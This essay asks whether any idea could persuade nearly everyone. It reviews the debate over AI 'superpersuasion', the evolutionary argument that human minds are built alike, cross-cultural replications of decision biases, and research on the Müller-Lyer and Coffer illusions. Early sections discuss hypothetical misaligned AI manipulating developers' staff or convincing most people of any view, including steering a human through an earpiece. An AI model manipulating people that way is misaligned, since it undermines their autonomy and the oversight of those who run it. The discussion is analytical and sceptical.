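The "epistemic black holes" described in that August 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill would meet several of these conditions by definition. Delivering one would require little more than getting people to consider the idea, and if people then resisted second thoughts, the effect would last. It is still unknown whether any such idea exists and whether anyone will come across it.

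Moorhouse and MacAskill give no evidence on either point. The suggestion takes up one sentence in a list of "blockers", their word for things that could keep a society from ever reaching the conditions in which people might converge on good values. It follows a more modest worry, that people could hold false beliefs about non-moral matters because those beliefs have more memetic power than the true ones, meaning that they spread better from one mind to another. That worry requires only a false belief with an advantage over its rivals, whereas a black hole requires an idea that hardly anyone can consider and reject. Moorhouse and MacAskill name no example of such an idea and cite no study of one. An untested possibility may deserve a place on a list of ways the future could go wrong, but it cannot raise anybody's estimate of T by much.

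### The dispute over "superpersuasion"

Most of the recent argument about whether anything could persuade nearly everyone concerns AI, under the name "superpersuasion", but the participants do not agree on what the word means. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a paper on the risk that AI systems might manipulate staff at the companies developing them, describes an extreme version in which a system could reliably "convince most humans of any viewpoint within a single conversation". Jack Clark (2026) uses the word for something much smaller in a headline in *Import AI 462*, his newsletter on AI research. He was reporting on experiments in which AI systems did better than skilled human persuaders, for instance by getting people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did. The title of the research paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*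 (2026), makes only this narrower claim.

Sceptics tend to attack the demanding version, which requires a system that could convince most humans of *any* viewpoint. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in *levels of superpersuasion*, is confident that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way", he says. He is very probably right, and if most people would resist as he expects to, no system could meet this definition.

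Like the reversing machine, Caplan's refusal leaves open whether some particular belief could win over most people. Capture requires only one idea, and it could be one that people find attractive. The idea could work through years of repetition and still leave millions of people unconvinced.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills* (2026), complains that sceptics also demand too much when they count persuasion only if an AI can do it cold, in one attempt, with nothing but text. He replies that an AI that needed a human presence or a friendly social setting could arrange one, if necessary by telling a person what to say through an earpiece. He also describes the more general mistake of treating proof that an ability has an upper limit as proof that humans are already close to it. That criticism is fair, since even the best orators in history did not test the limits of persuasion. But he argues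 that a much more capable AI, with the same tools as a human, would persuade better than any human mainly on the grounds that he finds this obvious. Even if he is right, such an AI could still fall far short of persuading nearly everyone.

Capture requires people to believe something and to go on believing it when they reflect. Some people who believe in superpersuasion count bribery, blackmail and drugs as forms of it. These can make people act, and an AI that used them might be very dangerous, but including them can change the subject from belief to action. A man who is paid to open a door has not adopted an idea, and he may open it for the other side tomorrow if they pay more.

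The two camps may be closer than they sound. Like Caplan, *levels of superpersuasion* considers "arbitrary behavioural control", the highest of its five levels, very unlikely. The highest level it finds credible is an AI about as persuasive as the most persuasive people in history, working on a great many people at once and choosing what each will find most convincing, which would still be worrying. The post has doubts even about this level, because famous leaders may have owed much of their success to circumstances that nobody could reproduce at will. Tailoring might also add little, since the post doubts that distinguishing more than about a hundred types of listener would make much difference. But if people are that easy to sort, the persuader's task is also simpler, because about a hundred versions of a message would suit all of humanity.

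## Why human minds are built alike, and where they differ

An input can work on nearly everyone only if nearly everyone has the mental machinery it works on. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990) that people do share their mental machinery, even though everyone except identical twins has a unique set of genes. They argued that people share it because humans reproduce sexually.

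### Ten genes that work only together

Tooby and Cosmides's argument concerns complex adaptations. An adaptation is a feature that spread because it helped its bearers or their relatives reproduce. A complex adaptation, such as the eye, has many interdependent parts, and they say it takes hundreds or thousands of genes to build one.

Each child receives a random half of each parent's genes. This breaks up a set of genes that worked well together in one parent, unless the other parent has the same set. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a case where only women carry the genes for female organs and only men carry those for male organs. Children would then inherit only part of each set. In fact both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both designs, and a switch on the Y chromosome determines which set becomes active.

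A simplified case shows how severe the problem is. Suppose that a mental mechanism requires ten genes, and that having one doesn't change the chance of having another. If a share p of the population has each gene, the share with all ten is p¹⁰. The table shows the results for mechanisms that require ten genes and a hundred.

| Share of people with each gene | Share with all 10 | Share with all 100 |
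|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 1,000 | practically nobody |
| 90% | 35% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If half the population carries each of the ten genes, even the rare person with all ten will seldom pass on the full set. Suppose a child gets its version of each gene from one parent or the other with equal chance, and the second parent is a random member of the population. Each gene then reaches the child with probability 0.75, and only about 6 per cent of children get all ten. If 99 per cent of the population carries each gene, about 95 per cent of children do.

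Natural selection would also barely favour such genes while they were uncommon. Suppose the complete set of ten gives its bearer 5 per cent more children and an incomplete set makes no difference. If half the population carries each of the other nine genes, only one in 512 carriers of the tenth has the complete set, so the tenth gene raises its carriers' average number of children by about 0.01 per cent. If 99 per cent of the population carries each of the other nine, the tenth raises that average by about 4.6 per cent.

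Yudkowsky used the same reasoning in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). In his example, six interdependent genes are each present in 10 per cent of people, so only one person in a million has all six. He inferred that a complex adaptation has to evolve one gene at a time. Gene A spreads first because it is useful by itself. Once nearly everyone has A, a gene B that depends on A can spread, and then a gene C that depends on both. By then A is hard to replace, because a change that would improve A alone may stop B and C from working.

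He concluded that no group of humans can have elaborate mental machinery that the rest lack, and that Einstein's brain must have had very nearly the same design as a village idiot's. He wrote that people "must all be very nearly clones". He cited as confirmation the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits found in every known society, such as telling stories, making promises and feeling sexual jealousy. He also cited facial expressions of emotion, although psychologists dispute how uniform these are. Such lists are weaker evidence than the genetic argument, because people everywhere also face many of the same problems and might learn the same habits.

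One reader of the essay objected that gene B can still spread when only 20 per cent of people have gene A, provided that B does no harm without it. Selection for B is then five times weaker, but may still be strong enough for B to spread. The objection is right for a pair of genes, but if a mechanism needs ten genes, each at 20 per cent, only about one in two million carriers of any one of them has the other nine. The essay's argument is therefore strong for elaborate mechanisms but weak for features that depend on two or three genes.

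The calculation also assumes that genes are inherited independently, but genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. Tooby and Cosmides accepted that this might keep a few cooperating genes together for a while, but they knew of no human case where it had kept twenty together, let alone a hundred.

Even if everyone carries the genes for a mechanism, it may not be active in everyone. Diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, and egg temperature determines an alligator's sex. People could likewise carry the genes for two temperaments and develop one or the other depending on their circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides knew of no physically distinct human types other than those of sex and age, but they left open whether psychological types exist. If they do, an idea that relied on one temperament might fail on everyone who had developed the other.

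### The same layout in different materials

Tooby and Cosmides think parasites largely explain why people differ genetically when their design has to be so uniform. A disease-causing microbe may go through nearly a million generations in one host's lifetime, so it can adapt closely to that host's proteins. It can then infect every genetically identical host just as easily. Sexual reproduction protects children by giving them a new mixture of proteins.

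They compare people to three houses with identical floor plans, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites that eat the wooden house cannot eat the stone one, but the residents find the rooms in the same places. Similarly, human proteins vary a great deal from person to person, while the organs they make up have the same design.

The comparison has an implication for persuasion that Tooby and Cosmides do not discuss. Varied materials keep termites out of houses, but they would not hinder a burglar who had learned the floor plan the houses share. A message acts on how a mind processes information, which is more like the floor plan than the materials. The genetic diversity that protects humanity from a single plague may therefore offer little protection against a single idea.

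A weakness can also be universal without being an adaptation. Everyone's bones are white, but selection favoured bone for its rigidity, not its colour. If a mechanism that everybody has goes wrong on a certain kind of input, the fault may be as widespread as the mechanism. Selection would tend to remove faults that greatly reduced the number of children people's ancestors had, so those that remain are more likely to have done little harm in the past. They might do great harm now if nobody had the means to exploit them until recently.

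### How strongly a mechanism works

The genetic argument establishes that nearly everyone has a complex mechanism, but not how strong it is or how easily something sets it off. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a mechanism for aggression that all humans have, with a threshold that varies for genetic reasons, so that some people have a "shorter fuse" than others. Stomachs likewise differ in size, shape and acidity but share the same basic design.

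The heritability of a trait is the share of the *differences* between people that comes from differences in their genes. Almost everyone is born with two legs, so the number of legs has a heritability of about zero, even though genes specify it. Finding that quick temper is heritable helps explain why some people anger more easily than others, but it isn't evidence that some people lack the mechanism for anger.

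Experience also affects how readily an inherited mechanism responds. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that someone whose partner is more attractive than they are may become jealous on weaker evidence. If they are right, the same mechanism will respond differently in people who lead different lives, and a person's threshold for jealousy may change over the years.

Another reader of *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* thought these differences made the whole idea empty. Everyone may have the capacity for pity, he wrote, but the amount varies enormously from person to person and situation to situation, and psychopaths have none. He concluded that we can't learn from the idea how much pity a stranger will feel, or whether they will feel any.

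He is right that we can't tell from a shared mechanism how many people an appeal to pity would move, but we can learn something about how a persuader could move more of them. Suppose that people's capacity for pity is spread evenly from 0 to 10. A charity's appeal that works on everyone above 5 moves half of them. A more harrowing appeal that works on everyone above 1 moves 90 per cent, unless it repels some people the milder one would have won over. A stronger appeal can therefore move people who feel little pity, but no appeal to pity will work on someone who has none.

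Such gaps may be more common than they seem. A third reader mentioned that perhaps 2 per cent of people cannot recognise faces, and that many of them hide it by learning other ways to tell people apart. If the mind has 500 mechanisms and each is missing, independently, in 1 per cent of people, the average person lacks five, and fewer than one person in a hundred has them all. A single input could still work on 99 per cent of people if it depended on only one mechanism, but an input that depended on twenty would fail on about 18 per cent.

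Kaj Sotala questioned the idea of psychological unity in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), which summarises Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's book *The 10,000 Year Explosion*. Cochran and Harpending accept that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations in the past 50,000 years, but they emphasise how fast simpler changes can spread. Some 7,000 or 8,000 years ago, nobody in central and northern Europe had the gene that lets adults digest milk, and about 80 per cent of people there do today. Dogs show how much breeding can change behaviour in a few centuries. According to the book, a border collie learns a new command after about five repetitions, while a basset hound needs eighty to a hundred.

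This evidence is largely compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's account. They use the milk gene themselves as an example of an adaptation simple enough for one gene to specify, and they expect selection to have shifted some psychological thresholds slightly in different places. The dogs fit the same pattern, since both breeds can learn commands but need different amounts of repetition.

Cochran and Harpending weaken one of Tooby and Cosmides's supporting points. Tooby and Cosmides report that 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within local groups, 8 per cent between tribes or nations, and 7 per cent between races, and they take this to show that no group is a separate type. But about 70 per cent of the genetic variation in dogs lies within breeds, and breeds still differ markedly, so the overall percentage doesn't show how much groups differ in any one trait. Neither that percentage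 nor the examples of milk digestion and dog breeding are evidence for the much more contentious claims in Cochran and Harpending's book that recent selection made some human populations more intelligent or more submissive than others.

### Learned differences in how people reason

The philosopher Joshua Fost argues in *Are there psychological species?* (2014) that people do not all have the same reasoning processes, or at least do not combine them in the same way.

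He uses the perceptron, an early type of artificial neural network, to explain what a difference in kind would be. A single-layer perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold t. No choice of weights and threshold will make it switch on only when exactly one input is 1. For it to stay off when both inputs are 0, t must be at least 0. For it to switch on for either input alone, w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron also switches on when both inputs are 1. Solving the problem requires a change in structure, such as adding a second layer, rather than different settings.

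Fost's human example is a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate for a disease that 1 per cent of people have. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, while 99 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive. A patient who tests positive is therefore 50 per cent likely to be ill, but many people think the figure is about 99 per cent. Someone who knows Bayes's rule can work out the right answer, and many who don't know it insist that 50 per cent cannot be correct. People who make this mistake tend to repeat it on similar problems, so Fost thinks they lack a procedure for solving them and are not just careless.

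This shows that people reason differently, but not that they differ in the way the two perceptrons do. The single-layer perceptron can never compute the function, whereas most people who get the medical question wrong could probably learn the method. Fost stresses that people acquire many of these procedures from their culture. People have to learn how to calculate a statistical test, but at around seven months, infants everywhere seem to start expecting objects to continue to exist when out of sight.

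His argument is therefore compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's. Sexual reproduction breaks up sets of genes, but a teacher can pass on a method whole. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether the rule about universal design also applied to ideas, and was told that it did not, because people can change many parts of an idea at once. Two people with the same inherited architecture can thus have very different ways of deciding what to believe.

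Those learned differences could protect some people from an idea that captures others. Fost describes how believers can fit almost any evidence to a conspiracy theory. They count supporting evidence in its favor and treat a lack of evidence as proof that the conspirators have covered their tracks. Only someone who has learned to distrust claims that no evidence could count against is likely to see this as a flaw. A society that taught this distrust widely would have more people who resisted such ideas, although people who know a rule do not always apply it.

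Fost finds less variety on moral questions than one might expect. He discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people judge actions by fairness, harm, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals give fairness and harm much more weight than the other three, while conservatives weight all five about equally. Fost classes this as a difference in settings because both groups respond to the same five considerations. If Haidt's theory is correct, an appeal to loyalty has some influence on almost everyone, but much less on some people than on others.

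### Testing biases across countries

Genetics gives a reason to expect that humans share weaknesses, but only experiments can identify them. Biases in judgement are natural candidates, and researchers have repeated several well-known experiments on them in many countries.

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri and colleagues, 2020) repeated a 1979 study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman and Tversky had asked students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States to choose between gambles, and found that the choices departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. A person shows the "certainty effect", for example, by choosing a sure £30 over an 80 per cent chance of £40, but a 20 per cent chance of £40 over a 25 per cent chance of £30. The second choice is the first with both probabilities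 divided by four, so under expected utility theory a person who prefers the sure £30 should also prefer the 25 per cent chance of £30.

Ruggeri and colleagues gave 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. One question had produced no clear preference in 1979, which left 16 to reproduce. The pooled answers from all the countries favored the same option as in 1979 on 15 of the 16. The theory rests mainly on comparisons between pairs of questions, like the two choices above, and 12 of the 13 also reproduced.

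Within single countries the results were a little less regular. Sixteen questions were tested in each of 19 countries, and the effect appeared in 247 of the 304 tests, or 81 per cent. The success rate varied much more between questions (15 to 100 per cent) than between countries (69 to 94 per cent). Some of the failures may also reflect small national samples, which had 111 to 327 people.

Ten of the 13 comparisons reproduced in every country. The other three all concerned the "reflection effect", the tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses. One of them reproduced in only 16 per cent of countries, because people had no clear preference on either of its two questions.

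The effects were less stable in size than in direction. Of the effects measured in individual countries, 77 per cent were smaller than in 1979. The original samples had between 64 and 141 people per question, and small studies that attract attention often overestimate effects. On every question, the size of the preference also varied between countries by more than chance would explain.

A bias can appear in every country without appearing in every person. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky built on their results, could account for 91 per cent of the choices in the study by Ruggeri and colleagues. But expected utility theory could also account for nearly half of those, so only 47 per cent of all choices favoured prospect theory over expected utility theory. The most common number of such choices per person was five.

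*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) covered a wider range of psychology, repeating 28 classic and recent experiments with 15,305 participants at 125 sites in 36 countries. About half of the original effects reappeared. The sizes of the results depended more on the effect tested than on the sample or setting, and differed little between rich Western societies and others.

That uniformity is less impressive than it sounds, because an effect that doesn't exist will be about zero in every sample. Eleven of the 28 effects varied between samples by more than chance would explain, and only one of these was close to zero overall. Most of the other ten were among the largest effects in the project. If all ten were among the 14 or so effects that replicated, most of the real effects varied from place to place, although usually only slightly.

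### Who took part

In 2010 the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan warned that their colleagues were drawing conclusions about all humans from people who were Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). These people might be unusual even in basic ways, such as how strongly they see some visual illusions. A bias found in American students could therefore come from American schooling rather than from a design all humans share.

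Sampling more countries only partly answers this. Fourteen of the 19 countries in Ruggeri and colleagues' study are in Europe, and the other samples came from the United States, Australia, Chile, mainland China and Hong Kong. None came from Africa or South Asia. About 67 per cent of the participants had been to university, and the share was highest in mainland China, at 86 per cent. The participants' median age was 29, and they answered online. A Chinese graduate may have more in common with an Italian graduate than with a Chinese farmer who left school at twelve.

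Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan later joined Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues in criticizing how *Many Labs 2* compared WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures, in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024). In the paper's manuscript, they object that the project sampled mostly WEIRD people around the world and that no theory of culture guided its choice of experiments and sites. To test whether culture alters an effect, researchers need a reason to expect a difference and a sample from the places where they expect it.

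This criticism makes the finding of uniformity much less secure, but it is not evidence that the biases vanish elsewhere. Tooby and Cosmides's argument suggests that they might persist, at least where a bias comes from an elaborate inherited mechanism. It also suggests that their strength will vary, since circumstances can alter a mechanism's settings and these samples covered only a narrow range of human lives. In a short book, *Human Cognitive Diversity* (2025), the philosopher Ingo Brigandt discusses how researchers should investigate and explain such variation, and he considers some current methods in the cognitive and behavioural sciences more useful for this than others.

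There is therefore better evidence that people share the direction of many biases than that they share the size. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's comparisons came out the same way in all 19 countries, but the strength of the preferences varied between countries and was generally lower than in 1979. Even the direction is uncertain for the reflection effect and for any bias tested only on educated people. Many people may also not show a bias that is common in their country. If 60 per cent of people in one country and 80 per cent in another prefer the sure gain, both countries show the same bias, but a persuader who relied on it would fail with 40 per cent of people in the first and 20 per cent in the second.

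## Illusions that remain after we know they are illusions

Even when most people share a bias about gambles, many others do not. Some visual illusions seem to come closer to affecting everyone, and they still work on people who know exactly what the trick is. The most studied is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889.

```
   <──────────────>

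   >──────────────<
```

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two horizontal lines are equally long but have different short strokes, called fins, at their ends. The upper line's fins fold back over it like arrowheads, while the lower line's fins spread outward like the fork of a Y. To most people, the lower line looks clearly longer. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes one experiment in which the upper line had to be 28 per cent longer than the lower one before people judged them equal.

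An experimenter can make the effect stronger or weaker by changing the fins. Dewar (1967) varied their length and angle and collected thirty judgements from each of ten people for every version. The average error was about 3 millimetres with one-centimetre fins set at 120 degrees, and about 12 millimetres with four-centimetre fins set at 30 degrees.

The fins make the forked line look longer whether it is equal to the other line or slightly shorter, so the illusion's effect on perception passes the test for a shared exploit. This doesn't show whether people also believe what they see.

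### Why a ruler does not help

The forked line still looks longer after we measure the two lines and find them equal. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor used this fact as evidence for his theory that the mind contains modules, which are systems specialised for particular tasks. Their essential feature is encapsulation, which means that a module can use only a restricted body of information, whatever else the person knows.

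Fodor thought that vision was a module, or several. On his account, the visual module works out how long the lines are from the pattern of light that reaches the eyes and from whatever rules it contains. The result is how the lines look. The module has no access to the person's belief that the lines are equal, so after the measurement it has the same information as before and produces the same result.

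Fodor's larger purpose was to answer the many philosophers of science who had come to think that what scientists observe depends on the theories they already hold. If that were true of all observation, two scientists with rival theories might be unable to settle their dispute by looking, because each would see what their own theory led them to expect. Fodor replied in 1984 that practically everybody with an interest in popular psychology has heard about the Müller-Lyer lines. If any belief could change how something looks, the belief that these lines are equal should, but they still look unequal to people who know about the illusion.

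The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the same figure to argue that visual processing is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that its output does not change when the person learns that it is wrong. Encapsulation would explain this, but the belief about the ruler might instead reach the visual system and carry too little weight there to change the result. One belief failing to affect one figure is also rather weak evidence that no belief ever affects what people see.

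Henrich and the philosopher Robert McCauley made the main challenge to this use of the illusion in 2006. They relied on reports that people in some societies see the illusion only weakly or not at all. If those reports are right, upbringing helps determine how the visual system works, and people differ in how they see even Fodor's favourite example.

McCauley and Henrich distinguished two ways in which knowledge and experience might affect perception. In synchronic penetration, what a person knows now changes what the person sees now. In diachronic penetration, years of experience gradually alter the visual system. Amir and Firestone point out that theories of modularity usually allow the second. So the challenge doesn't affect the claim that measuring with a ruler won't dispel the illusion for someone who already sees it. It does threaten Fodor's hope that all observers share some neutral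 ground, and it would also mean that the illusion isn't a weakness common to the whole species.

### What repeated viewing changes

The Müller-Lyer illusion weakens when people look at it for long enough, although knowing about it has no visible effect. Psychologists call this weakening illusion decrement. *Stimulus Determinants of the Müller-Lyer Illusion and its Decrement* (Dewar, 1965) reports five experiments on it with 456 people. In Dewar's later experiment with different fins, the error also shrank with practice.

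The illusion doesn't seem to disappear completely with practice. In *The assessment of components involved in illusion formation*, Girgus, Coren and colleagues had people view one of two forms of the figure for ten minutes a day on five successive days. The illusion shrank and then levelled off, remaining larger in the form whose parts had more opportunity to interact in the early, structural stages of vision. One interpretation is that practice can reorganise a cognitive part of the illusion but doesn't affect a structural part.

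Some of the decline may depend on how experimenters measure it. People in these studies often adjust one line until it looks equal to the other. The thesis *Destruction of the Müller-Lyer Illusion as a Function of Procedure and Pretraining* found that how the experimenter sets the figure before each adjustment may determine whether any decline appears.

Still, practice with one version of the figure also weakens the illusion in similar versions. In Porac and Coren's *Transfer of illusion decrement*, the amount of weakening that carried over did not depend on whether people noticed that the figure had changed, or on changes to its local details. The weakening therefore looks more like a slow adjustment within vision, which the viewer need not understand, than a correction that viewers work out and apply. To apply a correction, they would presumably need to recognise when it was appropriate.

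We might expect years of examining images for a living to have more effect than five days in a laboratory. Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, compared 44 people who interpret medical images, with an average of twelve years' experience, with 107 students. All of them had to pick the larger or longer of two shapes, usually with misleading surroundings. The researchers told them to go by first impressions and not to try to see through the illusions.

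The experts did better than the students on the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks bigger among small circles than among large ones. They answered 49 per cent of the misleading trials correctly, against 29 per cent for the students. They also did somewhat better on the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer (61 per cent against 52). On the Müller-Lyer figure, they had no advantage when the lines differed in length by 4 to 20 per cent, but when the difference was 28 or 36 per cent they got 96 per cent correct, against 87 for the students. The two groups did equally well on a fourth illusion, which used drawings of tabletops.

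The experts may already have been less susceptible to the illusions before they trained. If their work had made them less susceptible, those with more years of experience and those who viewed more images each day should have done better, but neither factor predicted how well they did. The study is therefore better evidence that susceptibility varies between people than that anyone can train it away.

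These results suggest that a weakness that survives correction may not be permanent. People still see the Müller-Lyer illusion after learning that the lines are equal, but hours of viewing reduce it, even if nobody tells them about the lines. A population could therefore still have such a weakness after reflecting on it and understanding it fully.

### The carpentered world

The reports McCauley and Henrich relied on came mainly from one study. The psychologists Marshall Segall and Donald Campbell and the anthropologist Melville Herskovits published it in *Science* in 1963 and at greater length in a 1966 book. Over six years, they and their collaborators tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups, including groups in the Philippines, the Kalahari Desert and the suburbs of Chicago.

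Each person looked at twelve drawings of the Müller-Lyer figure and said which of the two lines was longer. The difference between the lines' real lengths varied from drawing to drawing. A person's score was the number of answers that matched the illusion. People in Evanston, Illinois, scored high. Many of the African and Asian groups scored much lower, and the San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, hardly seemed to see the illusion.

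Segall and his colleagues attributed the difference to carpentry, and the psychologist Richard Gregory had worked out how carpentry could cause it. When you look at the corner of a room from inside, the vertical edge is the far part of the scene, and the edges of the ceiling and floor spread away from it like the fins of the forked line. The outside corner of a building is the near part of the scene and looks like the arrow line. If two lines take up the same amount of space in the eye's image, the more distant one must be longer, in proportion to its distance. A visual system accustomed to corners would therefore enlarge the forked line. People who grew up among round huts would not have this habit.

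This is a good explanation, and it made the illusion famous outside vision science. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan used the illusion as the leading example in their 2010 warning about WEIRD samples and called it a culturally evolved by-product. If they were right, most people who have ever lived may not have seen the illusion.

### Guppies, dots and restored sight

Amir and Firestone think this is almost certainly false. They argue from five kinds of evidence that the illusion is innate and very old.

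Other animals are susceptible to the illusion too. Maria Santacà and Christian Agrillo trained guppies to expect food at the longer of two lines. When the lines were equal in length and had fins, the guppies swam to the one whose fins forked outward. They had grown up in a transparent tank with gravel and plants, where they could have seen the inside of a corner but never the outside. Yet each kind of fin had its usual effect even when the other line had none. Pigeons, parakeets, capuchin monkeys and a species of lizard also behave as if they see the illusion. Dogs live among more carpentry than almost any other animal, but one study of pet dogs in Britain found no sign that they see it.

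The second kind of evidence comes from landscapes. Catherine Howe and Dale Purves used a laser scanner to record the distance of every point in pictures of grass, trees and gentle slopes, then looked for places where the image matched the Müller-Lyer figure. Forked patterns were more likely than arrow patterns to come from things that were physically longer. Adding pictures of buildings did not strengthen this tendency. So if people learn the illusion from their surroundings, they should learn it as well on a hilly savanna as in a city. Amir and Firestone use this result to argue against the view that only Western surroundings could produce the illusion, but they do not claim that the illusion comes from such statistics.

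The figure also produces the illusion without straight lines. Semicircles can replace the fins, or nine dots in three groups can replace the whole drawing. Even the gap between two people's noses looks different depending on whether they face each other or face away. This argument is the narrowest of the five because it counts only against theories that depend on straight lines or sharp angles, but nearly all the cultural theories do.

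Fourth, people can feel the illusion. In a 1992 experiment by Suzuki and Arashida, blindfolded volunteers ran a finger along raised versions of the lines. The arrow line had to be 30 per cent longer to feel equal, nearly the same as the 28 per cent for vision. Later work found that people who were more susceptible by sight were also more susceptible by touch. People blind from birth feel the illusion about as strongly as anyone else. Gregory's explanation depends on how a solid corner projects onto a flat image, and touch provides no such image.

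Nine children in north India had been blind since early infancy with dense cataracts until surgeons gave each of them a new lens in one eye. Two days later, soon after the eyepatch came off, Tapan Gandhi and colleagues showed them several versions of the figure. All nine children chose the forked line as longer on every version. If each child had guessed on a single version, the probability that all nine would choose the forked line would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512.

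Henrich and colleagues objected in 2022 that the sample was tiny, the measure was crude, and nobody had established how much the children could see earlier in their lives. The sample is large enough for the question, because the cultural theory predicts that such children will not see the illusion at all. Some of them may have been able to tell light from dark, but that would hardly have taught them about the corners of rooms. The crude measure is a more serious problem, because making a child choose one line or the other can show that the child sees the illusion, but not whether it is as strong as in a child who has always been able to see.

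Gregory had studied a man who regained his sight after about fifty years of blindness and was largely free of such illusions. But one man tested after so long without sight is weaker evidence than the matching results from nine children, which the experiments on touch also support.

### A second look at the old results

Amir and Firestone then ask why Segall and his colleagues found such large differences. One problem is that other researchers often found different patterns. Around 1900, W. H. R. Rivers tested the illusion in the Torres Strait and southern India. He found it weaker among Murray Islanders than among the English. But the Urali and Sholaga people of the Indian forest, who lived in thatched huts, saw it more strongly than any other group he tested, including the English. In South Africa in 1970, another researcher found it stronger among rural than urban Xhosa people, the reverse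 of what the carpentry theory predicts.

Segall's three least susceptible groups also fit the carpentry explanation poorly. The San fit it, since they had little carpentry, but the other two groups were Bété farmers in the Ivory Coast, who lived in rectangular houses with rectangular doors and windows, and labourers at a gold mine near Johannesburg. According to the study's notes, only the San and the Zulu lived mainly in round houses. The Zulu, however, were slightly more susceptible than average.

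The researchers may have exaggerated the differences by how they handled the data. They discarded people who chose the forked line every time because such answers suggested confusion, though a strong illusion could produce the same answers. In some groups they discarded more than half the participants for this and similar reasons. They acknowledged that the Zulu score would have been closer to the Western ones if they had kept everyone. They also worked through interpreters they could not always check, and one tester admitted that he felt an impulse to correct people who gave an answer he didn't expect.

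This makes the old data a poor basis for saying that any society is free of the illusion, though it doesn't prove that the differences were zero. The results from children and guppies are good evidence that the illusion doesn't require carpentry. The claim that surroundings make an innate illusion somewhat stronger or weaker is harder to rule out. The genetic argument for a common human design would also lead one to expect this, because it allows the strength of a shared mechanism to vary.

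### Circles in the villages

A team that includes the psychologists Ivan Kroupin and Michael Muthukrishna has since reopened the dispute with different pictures. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared people from the United Kingdom and the United States with residents of a growing Namibian town and of rural Namibian villages. The villagers were Himba, whose traditional huts are round. The paper presents its results as evidence against Amir and Firestone's view that culture has little influence on vision.

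One of their pictures was the Coffer illusion, a black-and-white pattern that resembles a panelled ceiling. It contains both rectangles and circles, and viewers usually notice one shape well before the other. The researchers asked people what they saw and then whether they could see anything else. blue News' *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025) gives the results for all three groups:

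| What people saw | UK and US | Namibian town | Himba villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rectangles | 81% | few or none | under 2% |
| Rectangles first, then circles | about 17% | 13% | under 3% |
| Circles first, then rectangles | 3% | 67% | 48% |
| Only circles | 0% | 19% | 48% |

A related paper by the team, *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, adds the rows together. Among the British and American participants, 97 per cent saw rectangles first or saw only rectangles, while 96 per cent of the villagers saw circles first or saw only circles. A psychologist who had tested only the first group could easily have concluded that nearly all humans see rectangles.

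The team suspects that growing up among right angles explains the difference. The town's results fit this explanation only loosely. About 86 per cent of its residents saw circles first, far closer to the villagers than to the British and Americans, although they were much better than the villagers at finding the rectangles afterwards. The groups must also have differed in many other ways, such as schooling and familiarity with printed images. Reading seems an unlikely cause, given the study reported in *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* (Dolan, 2021), but that study concerned other illusions.

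The Coffer picture contains both shapes, so nobody who sees either one is making a mistake. About half the villagers and a fifth of the British and Americans also found the second shape when asked. The result may therefore reflect what people pay attention to more than what their visual systems can compute. Amir told Scientific American, in *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, that upbringing may well guide attention and so affect what people report seeing.

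Other pictures in the study are harder to explain in this way. Rogers (2025), in *Culture literally changes how we see the world*, a news story for *Science*, says that there were six illusions. According to an extract in the blog post *Culture literally changes how we see the world. Really!* (2025), the villagers differed overwhelmingly from the British and Americans on four of them, with the townspeople in between. In one picture, wavy lines look like zigzags to most people in industrial societies. In another, parallel lines seem to slant. Most of the villagers saw both sets of lines as they really are.

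If that result holds, some illusions that vision scientists took to be universal have little effect on many people. The result does not contradict the evidence about the Müller-Lyer figure, which is a different illusion and may have a different cause. As Scientific American noted, the study had not yet been peer reviewed, and it would take further research to show that buildings caused the differences.

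The Ebbinghaus circles fall between these cases. *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment*, a study of 336 people, found a robust illusion in British children from the age of seven or eight, but none in remote Himba children until nine or ten. The British remained more susceptible as adults. The psychologist Michael Frank and his team compared Americans and Chinese people and found no strong difference.

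People within one society vary widely too. *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?* tested 13 illusions and found little or no correlation between them, so a person who is strongly deceived by one illusion may be nearly immune to another. There seems to be no general susceptibility to visual illusions that would let an experimenter predict who will be easily deceived.

### The dress

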